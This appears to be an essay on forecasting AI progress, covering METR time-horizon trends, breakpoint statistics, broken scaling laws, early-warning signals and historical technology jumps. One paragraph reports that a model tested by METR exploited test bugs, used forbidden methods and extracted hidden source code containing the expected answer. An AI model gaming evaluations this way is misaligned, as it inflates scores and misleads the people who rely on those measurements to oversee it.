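Scott Alexander answered the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points out that it need not flatten just when somebody analyses it. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would soon level off, and the United Nations kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise. These examples are all failed predictions, so they don't show how often such predictions come true. He also notes that the airspeed record did flatten, at about 3,500 km/h, after rising through several generations of engine.

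Forecasters who understand what drives a trend should use that knowledge, Alexander argues. Those who don't should assume that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is T years old, this rule gives it a chance of

T / (T + s)

of lasting at least s more years. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

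The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was 2024, as Epoch's analysis suggests, T is about 2 and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The change could also be an acceleration. The rule describes only the plotted line, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate the chance of changes the line would not show.

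Results from later models are strong evidence against the low ceiling. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the interval started at 110 minutes, so a ceiling of 200 was still possible. METR first published an estimate for Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the paper. After the March correction, the interval for Opus 4.6 started at around five hours (300 minutes). Even METR's lowest adjusted figure, which excludes the public tasks and corrects for errors in task length, is just over five hours.

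The old exponential was also too low. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives about 400 minutes after six months, but Opus 4.6 reached about 720 by then (431 without the public tasks). The model with two S-curves stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it is also too low. Its prediction of a later plateau is harder to check because METR's tasks can no longer measure the leading models reliably.

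### What the horizon leaves out

A time horizon is useful only if it helps predict how AI will perform on work outside the test. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work.

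A gap between tests and ordinary work distorts a forecast of growth only if the gap changes. If real horizons were always a tenth as long as measured ones, both would double at the same rate, and the real line would be lower on the plot. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon for tasks at OpenAI, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. Four months at one company are too few to establish a trend, but this is the right kind of data for testing whether the gap is widening.

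Cheating can also change what a score measures. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A model that gets better at finding loopholes could raise its score abruptly without a comparable gain in useful ability.

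Combining many tests into one index can also hide differences between skills. Astra leads the overall Epoch index, but on software engineering alone it scores 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If AI research depends more on software engineering than on mathematics, the model that leads the overall index may not be the one that speeds up research the most.

### Testing for a break

Statisticians look for a change of slope by comparing one straight line with two that meet at a breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the test has to penalise the extra freedom. Epoch's analysis of piecewise lines used a standard penalty, the Bayesian information criterion. A breakpoint adds two adjustable numbers, its date and the change of slope, and with n data points the criterion accepts it only if the squared error falls by more than a factor of

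n^(2/n)

With 14 points, the number of models METR re-estimated in January 2026, the error has to fall by at least 31%. With 100 points, a 9% fall would be enough.

A curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly, so Epoch also tested each curve on data it had held back. It fitted the curve to the early models, predicted scores for the next six months, and repeated this with one more observation each time. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of straight lines. On some measures, these included curves with very different long-term predictions. Epoch therefore concluded that progress had sped up but could not give a precise growth rate.

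The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It may test skills that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the lack of a detected break is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Such tests also need time after the break. Suppose METR's doubling time suddenly halved from 196 days to 98. The horizon would be half a doubling above the old line after 98 days and a full doubling above it after 196. With intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, forecasters would probably need several new models over six months or more to be confident that the trend had changed. By then the faster trend would have produced about two doublings.

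### Scaling laws with a break in them

Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves whose slope changes on a log-log plot. With one break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−kf)

where y is the error, x is the scale of the model or its training, and a is the floor. Well below the break at d, the error above the floor falls with exponent c. Well above it, the exponent is c + k. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, and each extra break adds another factor with three more constants. The formula can describe the sudden improvement of models at arithmetic, which a single power law cannot.

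Describing a break after the fact is easier than forecasting it. The table shows how far the error falls below the original power law when k = 0.5, for a gradual break (f = 1) and a sharp one (f = 0.1):

| Scale, relative to the break | Gradual break | Sharp break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

The two breaks end up having almost the same effect. But a forecaster who can measure the error to within 1% would see no sign of the sharp break until x reached 86% of d. If compute doubled every 5.8 months, that would happen 38 days before the break.

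Even at the break, a forecaster could not tell from the data how large the change will be. The error at that point is 2^(−kf) times the value on the old line, which is 3.4% lower in this example. A change of exponent twice as large and twice as sharp (k = 1, f = 0.05) would give the same 3.4%. An infinitely sharp break would cause no deviation beforehand, so no fitting method could recover it from that curve. A forecaster would need a different source of information, such as the fine-tuned models that Snell and colleagues used to predict thresholds.

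### Early-warning signals

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews evidence from ecosystems, the climate and other fields that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. Since each disturbance lasts longer, successive measurements become more alike and fluctuations grow.

The magnet shows why. Below the critical point, each round of responses multiplies a small imbalance by about β. If random shocks of the same size arrive in every round, the correlation between one round and the next is β, and the variance of the imbalance is

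σ² / (1 − β²)

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. It is 1.3 times σ² at β = 0.5, 5.3 times at β = 0.9 and 50 times at β = 0.99. A forecaster could notice this growth without knowing β or the equation behind it.

The method requires a long, evenly spaced record of one system that changes more slowly than it recovers from disturbances. Telling a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 with reasonable confidence takes about 220 measurements at each stage. METR's series has a few dozen models at most, and each point is a different system, so the scatter around the line does not show how any one of them recovers. The method would suit groups of AI agents much better, because researchers can disturb a group on purpose and time its recovery.

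The signals can also fail to appear. In the magnet at β = 1.5, with most units at −1, the group jumps when the bias towards +1 reaches h = 0.21. The share of a disturbance that survives each round is 0.39 with no bias, 0.54 at h = 0.1 and 0.87 at h = 0.2, so most of the warning comes late. A large enough shock could tip the group at h = 0.1, long before recovery becomes very slow. If the control parameter moves quickly, there is also too little time to measure the signals.

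False alarms are possible too. With a steady bias of h = 0.05, the magnet has only a crossover, but the surviving share still rises from 0.50 at β = 0.5 to 0.79 at β = 0.9, before falling to 0.57 at β = 1.2. Someone watching the rise would wrongly expect a critical point. Fluctuations can also grow because the shocks are larger, as when a news event affects a whole market, even if the system's ability to recover hasn't changed.

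### How often technologies jump

When forecasters have no early measurement, they can ask how often technological trends have jumped in the past. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each produced, in a single step, more progress than the earlier rate would have produced in a century. The first nuclear weapons, for example, added about seven thousand years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram.

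Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen. The ten events do not give a reliable rate, because AI Impacts looked partly at trends where people had suggested a jump, and a random sample would probably contain fewer. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. For example, nuclear weapons did not clearly produce a jump in explosive power per dollar.

This definition also suits slow trends better than fast ones. At one doubling every 196 days, a century of progress on METR's chart would be 186 doublings. Even ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 400,000. A much smaller jump could still be a very abrupt change in AI by any practical standard. Because the survey counted only jumps that appear on a chart, it can't show how often a transition has happened while the chart stayed smooth.

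### When a smooth chart is not a warning

Forecasters can make the opposite mistake and treat a hidden transition as likely just because it is possible. The Chicago pile shows that a nearly exponential curve can precede a threshold, but nothing unusual follows many such curves.

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to a transition within the next year. If one were coming, the chart would look smooth until now with a probability of 90%. If none were coming, the probability would be 95%. After seeing a smooth chart, the chance of a transition should be

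0.05 · 0.90 / (0.05 · 0.90 + 0.95 · 0.95) = 4.7%

The smooth chart hardly changes the estimated chance of a transition. The less a coming transition would show in the data, the more nearly equal the chances of seeing a smooth chart with and without one, and the less the chart should shift the estimate in either direction. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a transition is 50% needs other evidence for it, such as a mechanism, a measured feedback or a smaller system that has already gone through the same change.

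### Claims that someone could test

"AI will go through a phase transition in 2028" is too vague to be useful, because almost any large change in that year could seem to confirm it. A usable claim names a control parameter, an order parameter and a threshold. The experiments on AI agents and on social conventions come closest:

| System | Control parameter | Order parameter | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
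| A large group of identical AI agents without a bias, each seeing all the others | Majority force β | Size of the lasting majority | β = 1 |
| People who match names in random pairs | Share of committed members | Share of the others who use the new name | About 24%, in Centola and colleagues' model |

Below the threshold, the share using the new name is small but not exactly zero, so it is an order parameter only in a loose sense. The theory would be wrong for that system if a group with β = 0.8 kept a lasting majority, or if the change did not sharpen in larger groups.

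Claims about self-improving AI are less complete. They specify a threshold, a total elasticity of 1, but nobody has measured the elasticity well. Crossing this threshold changes how the growth rate evolves instead of producing a new collective state, so "threshold" is a better term than "phase transition". For abilities inside a language model, a progress measure like those used to study grokking could provide the missing measurement if researchers knew the mechanism beforehand.

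Several measurements would make the charts more informative:

- Longer tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, so that horizons above 16 hours mean something.
- Scores for saved versions of one model, taken at compute steps of about 10% instead of a doubling, with several training runs at the smaller sizes.
- The dates on which developers finish training their unreleased models, since a release date can come months after an ability first exists.
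- The majority force and bias of each new model, in groups of several sizes and with the prompts that operators actually use.
- The time that groups of agents take to recover from a small disturbance, repeated as operators upgrade the models or add connections.
- Timed trials of how much a given gain in AI ability speeds up research, in place of engineers' guesses.

Testing saved versions and running timed trials would take the most resources, and only the developers could do either for the largest models. Measuring the majority force takes far fewer resources, because it only requires collecting many short answers from a model that is already available.
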